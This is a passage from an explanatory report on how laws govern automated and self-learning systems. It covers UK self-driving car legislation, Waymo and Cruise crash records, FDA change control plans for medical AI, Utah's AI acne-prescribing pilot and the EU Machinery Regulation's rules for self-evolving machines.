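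A car passes only for particular places and circumstances, which the authorisation must specify. It might pass for motorways in dry weather but not for country lanes. The operational design domain, which Tesla described in a manual and left its drivers to follow, therefore becomes a condition of the authorisation.

The government must write a statement of safety principles to decide what counts as safe. The principles must aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall. This is a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. But the Act contains no target crash rate, so the standard's effect depends largely on how the statement makes it measurable.

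Every authorised car needs an "authorised self-driving entity", a company of good repute and sound finances that has general responsibility for ensuring that the car continues to meet the self-driving test. This continuing duty fills a gap in ordinary safety law, which applies mainly to the product as sold. If an update makes the car worse at detecting cyclists, or if the car learns to drive badly, the company must fix the problem.

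The company faces sanctions if the car commits a "traffic infraction", meaning anything that would be an offence or incur a penalty charge if a person were driving. The transport secretary can then order the company to fix the cause, compensate road users or pay a fine, and can suspend the authorisation. A company that gives the government false safety information, or withholds information it must provide, commits a crime. Individuals can go to prison for up to five years, or 14 if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of the kind of incident that later killed or seriously injured someone. The basic offence also covers the person the company nominated to answer for the information and senior managers who agreed to the deception.

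### The user-in-charge and the request to take over

Some authorised features need a person in the car who could drive. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls this person the "user-in-charge" while the feature is engaged and they are in a position to control the car but are not controlling it. The user-in-charge cannot be guilty of an offence that arises from the way the car drives, such as speeding or running a red light.

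The immunity does not cover the person's own condition or qualifications, so a drunk user-in-charge commits an offence even if the car drives perfectly. It also does not cover unpaid tolls, or a person who tampers with the car to use the feature where it is not authorised. In other respects, the law still treats the user-in-charge as the driver.

The user-in-charge must stay sober partly because the car may issue a "transition demand", a request to take control by the end of a set period. The government must write rules to ensure that any user-in-charge, including one with a disability, can perceive the demand and has enough time to respond. The car must keep driving safely in the meantime, signal the end of the period, and respond safely if the person has not taken over by then.

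The last of these requirements matters most because it means the car's safety should not depend on a prompt response. In the Key Largo and Tempe crashes, the systems disengaged less than two seconds before impact. The Act sets no minimum time, but as Bainbridge warned, someone who has not been watching will need time to work out what is happening.

Other features have no user-in-charge, as in a driverless taxi whose passengers sit in the back. The car then needs a licensed operator with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. Using a car without such an operator or anyone in a position to control it would be a crime, punishable by up to life imprisonment if it causes a death.

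### The insurer pays first

Under the 2018 Act, if an automated car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer is liable for the damage. The victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the car was defective. The Act also covers accidents that the car only partly caused. The insurer cannot use policy terms to avoid this liability, except in cases involving unauthorised software changes or missed safety updates.

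The insurer can then claim against anyone liable under ordinary law, such as the manufacturer, as Herbert Smith Freehills' *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act* explains. Proving a software defect is still difficult, but the task falls to a company with engineers, lawyers and many similar claims to compare. The parents of the child hurt by the robot lawnmower had none of these. If the insurer cannot prove a defect, the manufacturer pays nothing, and the insurer bears the loss and will probably pass it on to car owners through premiums.

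The victim's compensation can still be reduced if the victim was partly to blame. The person in charge of the car can also claim for injuries, unless the accident was wholly due to their negligence in letting the car start driving itself when it was not appropriate. In that case, the insurer must still pay everyone else, according to *Insurance and the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* (Johnson, 2023).

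### A distracted occupant and an injured pedestrian

Suppose the 2024 Act is fully in force. A man is watching a film on his dashboard screen while his car drives itself on a road its authorisation covers. The car fails to brake for a woman on a crossing and breaks her leg.

If a car hits a woman on a crossing while driving itself, the insurer of the man who was its user-in-charge pays her once she shows that the car caused the accident while driving itself. Prosecutors cannot charge him over the driving, because he was the user-in-charge. The company responsible for its self-driving faces sanctions if the car committed a traffic infraction, which seems likely, since a human driver who hit someone on a crossing would probably have committed an offence. But if the company has been honest with the government, prosecutors cannot charge it over the driving under the 2024 Act. Even if the woman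 had died, they would have to use general criminal law, such as corporate manslaughter, which requires a gross breach of duty.

In another version, the car prompts the man to take over, but he keeps watching the film. Ten seconds later it hits the woman. He is still immune if he had 12 seconds to respond. If he had eight, his immunity has normally ended, and prosecutors can charge him with an offence such as careless driving. They still have to prove the offence, because the Act does not automatically attribute the car's behaviour to him.

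He regains his immunity if the collision happened because the car failed to deal safely with his lack of response. If the car continued towards the crossing at full speed, he has a good case. He needs only enough evidence to raise the issue, and prosecutors must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. His case is weaker if the car slowed gradually with its hazard lights on, as its authorisation required, and hit a woman whom an attentive driver would have steered around.

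| | No request to take over | Time to respond has expired, car responds safely | Time to respond has expired, car responds unsafely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the woman first | The insurer | The insurer | The insurer |
| Can prosecutors charge the man over the driving? | No | Yes | No |
| Can the company face sanctions? | Yes, if the car committed a traffic infraction | Only if the car committed a traffic infraction | Yes |

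The insurer's payment after the deadline depends on whether the feature is still engaged. A planned amendment to the 2018 Act would treat a car as driving itself for as long as the feature is engaged, and each authorisation has to define when that is. If the feature disengages at the deadline, the woman needs an ordinary claim against the man. His compulsory insurance would cover it, but she would have to prove that he was careless, which should be easy if he was watching a film.

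### How much of the law is in force

As of 12 June 2026, the 2024 Act's provisions on authorisation, operator licensing and the user-in-charge's immunity had not come into force, according to the Act's official text. The government cannot authorise any car until both Houses of Parliament have approved the statement of safety principles. The government published a draft of the statement in June and consulted on it until 9 September, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). The 2018 Act is in force but covers only cars on a government list. Authorisation under the 2024 Act is due to replace that list.

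The part on passenger services is further along. Since 15 May 2026 the government has been able to grant permits for taxi-like and bus-like services, including trials, with the consent of local licensing authorities. An authority that does not answer within six weeks counts as having agreed. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) discusses criteria for that consent, including road danger, accessibility and how the cars interact with emergency services.

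Lewis (2026) reported in *Uber just launched the UK's first autonomous rides in London* that Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying passengers in autonomous cars in London in September 2026, with drivers on board. A driver can still intervene, so the transfer of responsibility has not yet begun.

From 7 January 2027, companies marketing to the British public may use words such as "self-driving" and "driverless" only for cars that the government has listed or authorised. Simmons & Simmons list eight protected terms, and "autopilot" is not among them. A separate offence of confusing customers about what a car can do might cover that name, but it was not in force in June either.

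### Crash rates without a driver

The case for removing the driver rests largely on data from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, which operates in several American cities. In the main peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a Waymo team examined 56.7 million miles driven with nobody behind the wheel. The team sorted crashes into 11 types and compared the rate of each with human rates based on police reports and state mileage figures.

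Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, 92% fewer with pedestrians, and 82% fewer with cyclists and with motorcyclists, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. They also had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury. The reduction was largest at intersections, which is plausible because drivers there have to watch several directions at once, and a computer can do this without fatigue.

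An insurance study covering 25.3 million miles supports this result with a different kind of data. It found 92% fewer injury claims and 88% fewer property damage claims than for human drivers overall, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with recent cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 90% and 86%. Waymo took part in this study too, together with the insurer Swiss Re.

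Waymo also publishes its mileage, which no rule requires it to disclose. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, an American research body funded by insurers, reports that other companies do not publish theirs, so nobody can calculate how often their cars crash. The study also notes that driverless companies must report crashes to the federal regulator under special rules, while human drivers generally have to tell the police only about crashes that cause injuries or damage above a threshold, and many do not report even those. Researchers have to correct for this difference, which is easier for crashes with injuries than for minor bumps.

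*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the mileage problem by comparing the mix of crash types across all reporting companies. Its results are consistent with Waymo's low share of intersection crashes, but they cannot show whether any company's cars crash less overall.

Roughly one person dies on American roads for every 80 million miles driven, so deaths are too rare for a study of 56.7 million miles to show a difference in death rates. In its March 2026 update, reported by EVwire, Waymo claimed 82% fewer injury crashes over more than 220 million miles, although these are the company's own figures.

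The benchmark is also easier to beat than the British standard of a careful and competent driver, because Waymo compared its cars with actual human drivers, including careless ones. The reductions are so large that Waymo's cars might well meet the British standard, but the study did not test this. Waymo's staff also help the cars remotely, so the figures do not describe cars that operate without people.

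### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but still hit her, then stopped. It then pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the software had misclassified a frontal collision as a side collision. The car therefore pulled over, as it was programmed to do after a side collision to get out of traffic. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have realized the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

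A car can therefore be much safer than human drivers on average and still fail in a way that hardly any of them would. The crash also shows a weakness in requiring machines to respond safely when something goes wrong. As with stopping a drug pump, the safe response depends on the situation, which the car may have misread.

Cruise told reporters about the first impact but not about the dragging. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits, partly for misrepresenting safety information. In 2024 Cruise admitted giving federal regulators a false report and agreed to a $500,000 fine to avoid prosecution. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi service that December.

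Once the 2024 Act is in force, individuals responsible for conduct like this in Britain could face up to five years in prison. The 14-year maximum would not apply, because it covers only deception that comes before the injury.

### People in a distant control room

Operators of driverless fleets still employ people to help cars that get stuck or cannot determine how to proceed. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Cruise had about 1.5 workers for each car and that these workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Malay Mail's *London poised for Waymo's first European robotaxi service* (2026) reported a complaint by Steve McNamara, who leads an association of London taxi drivers, that such cars are less autonomous than their makers suggest.

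Under the 2024 Act's definition, a car is still autonomous if a remote worker responds to its requests for help, but not if that worker watches it continuously, ready to brake. This seems a sensible place to draw the line, since a worker who is only on call does not have to stay vigilant for hours, though they can still make mistakes.

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo taxi in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered no, and the car illegally drove past. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), which summarizes the NTSB's preliminary findings, adds that five other vehicles passed the bus and that nobody was hurt.

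Waymo's cars had also repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta, a wider pattern that the remote worker's error does not explain. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 to fix the problem. On 6 November 2026 the federal regulator NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing it. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Cars that share software can all receive a correction within days, but if the correction fails, they may all keep making the same mistake.

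In 2026 a Waymo taxi travelling at 17 mph in Santa Monica, California, braked but hit a child who had run out between queuing cars near a school. The child reported minor injuries. Unlike Cruise's car, the taxi stopped and stayed there until a remote worker, who had called the emergency services, directed it to the kerb. In August 2026 a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). The Cruise crash began similarly, but this sequence does not suggest that the Waymo was at fault.

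If a British remote worker made the Austin mistake, the transport secretary would have to look at both the operator and the authorised self-driving entity. The entity avoids sanctions for a traffic infraction if the operator's breach of its licensing rules was the sole cause. The entity could therefore blame the worker's answer, while the operator could reply that software fit to carry passengers should recognize a school bus on its own. A company that was both the entity and the operator could not shift the blame in this way.

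## Medical devices that change after approval

Under the new British law, one company has to keep a self-driving car safe as its software changes. Software in medical devices can also change after approval, but the FDA has traditionally assessed devices at a single point in time. Since the end of 2022, US law has let manufacturers ask in advance for permission to change a device, by submitting a predetermined change control plan. Because the FDA cannot test a version that does not exist yet, it approves a list of permitted changes, the tests that each new version has to pass and the limits on its performance.

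### Lost accuracy and the cost of freezing a device

A medical AI can be much less accurate in a new setting than where its developers built it. One example is Fibresolve, software that analyses lung CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) reports that on data from its development, the software flagged 67% of the patients who had the disease (its sensitivity). On 300 scans from hospitals that had played no part in the development, sensitivity was 41% (34 of 83 patients). The research team includes the manufacturer's chief executive.

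Part of this loss came from scans that the product was not meant for. A CT scan consists of cross-sections, and thinner ones show more detail. On scans with cross-sections thin enough to meet the device's label, the software found 22 of 40 patients, or 55%. With so few patients, the gap between 55% and 67% could be chance. On scans with thicker cross-sections, it found only 12 of 43, or 28%.

A locked model can also lose accuracy over time in the same setting, a problem called model drift. In *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, its review of the original device, FDA warned that the 300 test cases dated from 2005 to 2018 and might not represent modern equipment. Since then, doctors had also revised their guidelines for diagnosing the disease without surgery.

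A self-learning model might adjust to such changes, but it might also learn a hospital's mistakes, or improve on average while getting worse for one group. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 patients with a disease are under 70, and a model detects the disease in 80% of patients at every age. After learning, it detects 84% of cases in the younger patients and 60% in the older ones. Its overall sensitivity has risen to 81.6%, but it now misses 40 of every 100 older patients instead of 20.

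Gradual decline in performance is also hard to detect from outside. *AEGIS*, an October 2026 article on monitoring medical AI, points out that this decline is not a reportable event, so the FDA's adverse event database cannot capture it. Congress has told the FDA to report on whether it needs new legal powers to monitor AI devices after sale, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Requiring a new application for every significant change would be a safeguard, but it would delay improvements. The FDA took from 30 June to 7 November 2025 to clear a version of Fibresolve whose main novelty was a plan for future changes. At that pace, a manufacturer could release at most two or three improvements a year, and patients would meanwhile depend on a version that the manufacturer already knew how to improve.

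### The three parts of a plan

The FDA proposed change control plans in 2019, and Congress gave them a legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Section 515C removes that requirement if the change is consistent with a plan the FDA has authorised and the device keeps its intended use.

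FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives the detailed advice. The agency's August 2025 revision keeps the same three parts. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that relies on an authorised plan has to follow that plan.

The **description of modifications** lists each planned change and the reason for it. The manufacturer states how often it expects to update the device, whether people or software will carry out the updates, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA recommends keeping the list to a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Suitable changes include retraining on new data, accepting images from another make of scanner, and improving results for a group of patients that previously had too little data.

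The **modification protocol** sets out how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It covers four subjects:

- **Data:** where new data will come from, and how the manufacturer will keep test data away from the people and software that train the model.
- **Retraining:** which parts of the model may change, and what will trigger retraining, such as a measured drift in the data.
- **Performance:** which tests a new version must pass, with the pass mark fixed beforehand.
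- **Updates:** how the manufacturer will install the new version, tell users about it, monitor it and, if necessary, restore the old one.

The manufacturer should compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. The comparison with the original prevents small losses from adding up. If each version were allowed to be three percentage points less sensitive than the one before, five updates could lower sensitivity by 15 points without any of them failing a test. If a version misses its pass mark and the manufacturer cannot resolve the problem, it must record the failure and keep the version off the market.

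The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone, then of all the changes together. For example, a skin cancer program might be made more sensitive to faint marks and also start accepting pictures from cheaper cameras. Either change alone might be safe, but with both, the program could mistake the cameras' image noise for faint marks and raise many false alarms.

### Changes outside the plan

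The FDA illustrates the boundary with hypothetical devices, including an intensive care alarm that detects when a patient's condition becomes unstable. The alarm's plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original device's.

| Device | Allowed under its plan | Needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care alarm | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity inside the margin | Predicting instability before it begins |
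| Skin lesion software for doctors | Use on more smartphones whose cameras meet a set minimum | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or by patients themselves |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for one group of patients at particular hospitals | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol |
| Software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays | Higher sensitivity and more types of X-ray machine | Detecting air around a collapsed lung as well |

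A change can therefore fall outside the plan even if it improves the device. During permitted retraining, the intensive care alarm accidentally gained the ability to predict instability, but its plan contained no method for testing predictions. The ventilator's manufacturer had listed its change in the plan and departed only from the agreed way of testing it, but the change still fell outside the plan.

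If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device is generally "adulterated and misbranded", and the manufacturer may not sell it across state lines. The FDA can seize such devices or seek a court order. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new application. But the manufacturer decides whether a change fits the plan and records that decision in its own files. The FDA may not discover a mistaken decision until an inspection, a later application or an injury.

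### An update to Fibresolve

The FDA cleared the plan for Fibresolve in a letter dated 7 November 2025. Under the plan, the manufacturer, IMVARIA, may change the model's architecture, train it on new data and add inputs such as age, sex and lung function, as long as the software still uses the CT scan. Version 2 combines the original model with a second one that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of these is missing, the software uses version 1 instead.

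Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues tested both versions on the 300 scans. They measured sensitivity and specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom the software did not flag).

| Measure | Limits for version 2 | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Above 30%, and no more than 10 points below version 1 | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| Specificity | Above 80%, and no more than 10 points below version 1 | 86.6% | 88.0% |

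Version 2 had to meet these limits with statistical confidence, not just in the measured results. The 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1, so the team could rule out a loss of 10 points. Version 2 found 37 of the 83 patients with the disease, compared with 34 for version 1, and wrongly flagged 26 of the 217 without it, compared with 29. Differences this small could be due to chance. The test is good evidence that version 2 is not much worse than version 1, but not that it is better.

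Testing both versions on the same scans made the comparison fair, but it could not show whether both had become less accurate on modern equipment. A manufacturer that reuses those scans for every update may also select versions that happen to suit those 300 patients. The update did not improve detection where it was weakest. Among patients whose lungs still worked well, each version found only 11.8% of those with the disease.

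The evidence for the original device was also weak, and a plan that keeps later versions close to the original cannot make up for that. The original study compared the software's sensitivity with that of an expert panel, which found only 13% of the patients with the condition. For specificity, it used a fixed target of 80%, although the experts had reached 96%. The FDA objected that both choices favoured the device. It authorised the device for "a small probable benefit", as an aid to a discussion among specialists, and required a further study on modern scans.

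### How many devices have plans, and whether any learn in use

Few manufacturers have used the new option. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had a plan, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. For more than a quarter of these plans, the researchers could not find all four elements they looked for (the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and a plan for notifying users), so a hospital may know that its software can change but not how.

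*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%). The two studies evidently counted different sets of devices, but plans were uncommon in both.

A plan can cover updates without the device learning in use. Under the Fibresolve plan, the manufacturer builds and tests each release before it is used on any patient's scan. The FDA will also consider plans in which software updates the model automatically, and suggests that manufacturers set firm limits on such updates. But *AEGIS* still described marketed devices as "generally locked" in October 2026, and no authorised device appears to be publicly documented as learning in use without a release step.

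For a self-learning pain pump, such boundaries might include a cap on every dose and, as with the robot lawnmower, a stored set of test cases that each adjustment must pass. The test cases would be a safeguard only while they resembled the patients on the ward, and drift gradually reduces that resemblance.

### Changes fixed in advance under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a similar exception. After any "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, the manufacturer must put it through a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. As *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains, a change does not count as a substantial modification if the manufacturer defined it during the first assessment and recorded it in the technical documentation. The manufacturer of a self-learning pump could thus specify the permitted range of adjustments once, and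 the pump could learn within that range without a new assessment.

The Act does not specify how detailed this advance description must be, whereas the FDA asks manufacturers to list specific changes, each with its own test and pass mark. A manufacturer in Europe might write "periodic retraining to maintain accuracy" and learn only later whether an assessor considers that enough. If assessors accept such wording, the exception could cover changes that nobody has properly examined.

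Medical devices in the EU must also comply with the Medical Device Regulation, which has no direct equivalent to the AI Act's exception, so an update that the AI Act permits may still trigger a new assessment under the regulation. A proposed reform would add change control plans to the regulation, but only for changes that a manufacturer can anticipate when it applies for approval. Manufacturers of novel devices often cannot anticipate these changes, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*. The AI Act's exception has not yet been tested in practice, because the Act's duties for medical devices have not begun.

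### Utah's staged oversight of AI prescriptions

A regulator can also let a product operate under close supervision, then relax that supervision as evidence accumulates. Utah is trying this with an app from Nolla Health that has prescribed acne treatments without a doctor's visit since 5 October 2026. Patients scan their faces and answer medical questions, and the AI chooses among eight creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Utah suspended its rule that only licensed people may prescribe. The one-year pilot covers only adults with mild to moderate acne and excludes some groups, including pregnant patients.

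A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes to a pharmacy. For the next 400 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them afterwards. After that, doctors check only a sample. KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* reports that they draw the sample weekly, while HealthDay reports a monthly check of at least 10% of prescriptions. According to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*, Nolla must report adverse events to the state within 24 hours and disclose how often the doctors agree with the AI.

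Suppose the doctors find no errors among the first 100 patients. If the AI's true error rate is *p*, and errors occur independently, the chance of *n* patients in a row without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 3% and 100 patients, this is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%. An error-free run of 100 therefore shows with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3%. Dividing three by the number of patients gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

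| Patients without an error | Error rate is probably below | Errors still possible per 100,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 600 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The last column matters because, by Nolla's estimate, about 100,000 people in Utah have active acne at any time.

In Nolla's own tests, its AI agreed with doctors in more than 96% of cases, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*. If doctors disagreed with 4% of its prescriptions, and each disagreement counted as an error, the AI would have less than a 2% chance of getting through 100 patients without an error. It would typically make about four, which would show only that the true error rate was below about 9%. Some disagreements are harmless because two good doctors may prefer different creams, so the state has to define an error before it starts counting.

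"Error-free" also means only that no doctor noticed an error. A doctor who sees the AI's choice first may accept it because of automation bias. If a patient leaves a relevant condition off the questionnaire, both the AI and the doctor may miss it.

Even a flawless record for 500 patients would be weak evidence about rare harms or small groups of patients. If one patient in 10,000 had a severe reaction that a careful doctor would have prevented, there would be a 95% chance that none of the 500 had one. If 25 of the 500 had very dark skin, the absence of errors would show only that the error rate for such patients was below about 11%.

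The first 500 patients also wouldn't be good evidence about a later version of the AI, or about the same version after new phone cameras had changed the pictures it receives. The later samples are supposed to catch such problems, but they could be slow to do so. Suppose the app treats 1,000 patients a month, doctors check 100 of them, and the error rate rises to 1%. A month's sample would have a 37% chance of containing no errors. Doctors would need three months of samples to have a 95% chance of including at least one error, and by then about 30 patients would have received a wrong prescription.

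Those odds may be acceptable for acne creams, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, but they would not be for a drug that can kill at the wrong dose. The stages, as reported, also depend on how many patients the app has treated. Utah could strengthen them by making each step also depend on results, and by requiring doctors to approve the next 100 prescriptions in advance whenever Nolla significantly changes the model.

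## Factory machines with self-evolving behaviour

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will require manufacturers of self-learning machines to set limits that learning cannot override. The FDA, by contrast, asks medical device manufacturers to list future changes one by one. The Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. An amendment in July 2026 did not change that date, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a briefing from a French body concerned with occupational risks.

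One example is a driverless forklift that moves pallets in a warehouse where people also walk. It uses a camera model to recognize people, and slows or stops when someone is near. Like the robot lawnmower, the forklift comes in locked and self-learning versions. The self-learning version learns from stops that proved unnecessary and adjusts how early it brakes in each aisle.

### Design first, warnings last

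Annex III of the regulation, which contains the safety requirements, sets the order in which manufacturers must take protective measures (section 1.1.2). The manufacturer must first eliminate the hazard or, if that is impossible, minimize the risk through the design itself. It must then add guards and other protective devices against the remaining risks. It may rely on telling users about a danger only if the danger remains after both steps.

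The forklift's hazard is a heavy load moving near people. The manufacturer cannot eliminate this hazard while people share the floor, but it can limit the forklift's speed. Suppose the forklift takes half a second to react and then slows by 1 metre per second every second, because harder braking could throw off the pallet. At a speed of *v* metres per second, it needs 0.5*v* + *v*²/2 metres to stop. That is 6 metres at 3 m/s, 3 metres at 2 m/s, and 1 metre at 1 m/s. A lower speed therefore makes every later safeguard easier to build, since the camera has more time to recognize someone.

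The camera belongs to the second step. Under section 3.3.3, an autonomous mobile machine must work inside a zone enclosed by guards or protective devices, or carry devices that detect people and obstacles, or both if the risk assessment requires it. Floor markings, instructions and training come last. Section 1.2.4.3 allows an emergency stop button only as a backup to these measures.

The forklift may also have a remote supervisor, who can stop it, start it or move it to a safe position (section 3.2.4). It must not run unless this supervisory function is active. But its control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even while following the supervisor's orders (section 3.3). Designers must also avoid monitoring tasks that need lengthy concentration (section 1.1.6). This rule is close to Bainbridge's advice and would have been hard to reconcile with Uber's arrangement in Tempe.

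### The duties for machines that learn

The regulation's term for self-learning is "self-evolving behaviour". Some of the duties below apply only to machines with such behaviour, and others apply more widely.

| Duty | Where it is | What it means for the forklift |
|---|---|---|
| Assess hazards from foreseeable, intended evolution | Annex III, Part B, point 1 | Consider that the forklift may learn to brake too late |
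| Prevent changes to settings or rules that could create danger, including during learning | Annex III, section 1.2.1 | Fix a minimum braking distance that learning cannot reduce |
| Keep the machine within its "defined task and movement space" | Annex III, section 1.2.1 | Confine it to certain aisles and to moving pallets |
| Record data on safety decisions and keep them for one year | Annex III, section 1.2.1 | Store what the system detected and why it did or did not brake |
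| Make correction possible at all times | Annex III, section 1.2.1 | Let staff restore an earlier model or switch learning off |
| Have learning systems that ensure safety functions certified by an outside body | Annex I, Part A, points 5 and 6; Article 25(2) | Submit the collision-avoidance system for certification |
| Describe the system's data, testing and limitations, where appropriate | Annex IV, Part A, point (n) | Document which people and conditions the tests covered |

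The manufacturer must make the recorded data available only when a national authority makes a reasoned request for proof that the machine complies. The regulation gives an injured worker no right to see the data. A separate log must track new versions of safety software for five years after each upload, but a change that the forklift learns by itself may not count as an upload.

An outside body must certify the learning safety component whether the manufacturer buys it separately or builds it into the forklift. If it is built in, the body examines only that system. The Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the European Commission, confirmed in draft minutes from April that manufacturers cannot avoid this step. An ordinary device for detecting people is in a less strict category, so manufacturers can certify it themselves if they follow harmonized standards covering all the relevant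 requirements.

The regulation also has a rule for substantial modifications, but it is hard to apply to machines that learn. Article 3(16) defines such a modification as a change after sale that the manufacturer did not plan, that creates or increases a danger, and that requires certain new protective measures. Article 18 treats whoever carries it out as the manufacturer. A warehouse that retrained the forklift's model on its own footage might therefore take on the manufacturer's duties. If the forklift changed by itself, Article 18 would not apply to anyone, because no person carried out the modification. The original manufacturer would still have to correct or recall the forklift once it had reason to believe the machine no longer complied.

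### Whether a locked model can be "self-evolving"

The regulation does not define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025) argues that the term covers most machine-learning components, even those whose models the manufacturer has frozen. It reasons that a model evolves during training and that the results appear in use. Intertek sells certification, so it has a commercial interest in this reading.

Annex III better fits the narrower reading, in which only machines that keep changing after sale count as self-evolving. It refers to hazards that may arise over the machine's life from an "intended evolution", and to the machine's "learning phase", and both phrases suggest such changes. But one ground for requiring outside certification is uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology (Article 6(7)), and a locked model, which no longer changes, raises that problem too if its workings are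 opaque.

Most AI products are locked, so the answer determines whether outside certification covers most AI safety functions in machines or hardly any. The European Commission's official guide could settle the question, but the consultancy IBF Solutions says the chapters published ahead of it are drafts that may still change.

### Describing in advance what a machine may become

The risk assessment has to cover evolution that the manufacturer intends and can foresee when it sells the machine. If the forklift is supposed to learn when to brake, the assessment clearly has to cover braking too late in a quiet aisle. It is less clear that this requirement covers changes nobody intended. Section 1.2.1 covers many of them because it requires the manufacturer to prevent any self-generated change to settings or rules that could lead to danger, even if the manufacturer did not foresee it.

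Whether a manufacturer can test every form a model might take depends on what learning can change. If learning can adjust only three settings, such as speed, following distance and braking point, and each has ten possible values, there are 1,000 combinations, and engineers can simulate every one. But if it can adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an image into a decision, even 1,000 weights with only two possible values each would give 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰¹. Real models often have millions of weights, so no manufacturer can test them all.

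It can still limit what the forklift does, for example by defining its task and movement space. This keeps the forklift out of the staff canteen and stops it from lifting people. But most collisions would probably happen in the permitted aisles during permitted work, and this limit does not protect people there.

A locked safety layer would do more. A laser scanner could measure the distance to the nearest object, and a fixed rule could cap the speed so that the forklift can always stop within that distance. With 3 clear metres ahead, the cap would be 2 metres per second. The learning model could request a lower speed but never a higher one. The scanner would serve the same purpose as the robot lawnmower's contact sensor, but would act before contact. The locked layer could also save the manufacturer money. If it ensures safety by itself, the manufacturer could argue that the learning model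 performs no safety function and needs no outside certification.

The locked layer has weaknesses. A scanner mounted near the floor may miss a person leaning out from a shelf, and someone who steps out from behind a rack may be too close for the forklift to stop in time. If learning can only add caution, the forklift cannot learn to skip needless stops, which may be the reason the warehouse operator wanted a forklift that learns. Extra caution can also be dangerous, because a forklift that learns to brake harder may drop its load.

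If the camera model has to ensure safety itself, the manufacturer could keep each learned change inactive until it passes a fixed test. Showing that the model misses fewer than one person in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tests without a miss, by the same arithmetic used for Utah's acne app. A computer can run the model on that many stored images overnight, but the images may not resemble this warehouse. A site with 200 forklifts that learned separately would have 200 models to test. The manufacturer would also have to consider how the machines affect one another, because the risk assessment covers machines that work together as a single system.

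It would be much cheaper to collect data from all 200, train one model centrally and release a locked version. The Machinery Regulation allows self-learning safety functions, but it gives manufacturers good reasons not to sell them. It also doesn't prescribe any of the tests described here. Harmonized standards would normally supply such details, but EUROGIP reported in August 2026 that the regulation did not yet have any for AI.

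### The 2026 carve-out

In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus took machinery out of the AI Act's direct scope. Caroli reports that the change came after a deadlock in the negotiations, when France and Italy backed Germany's position.

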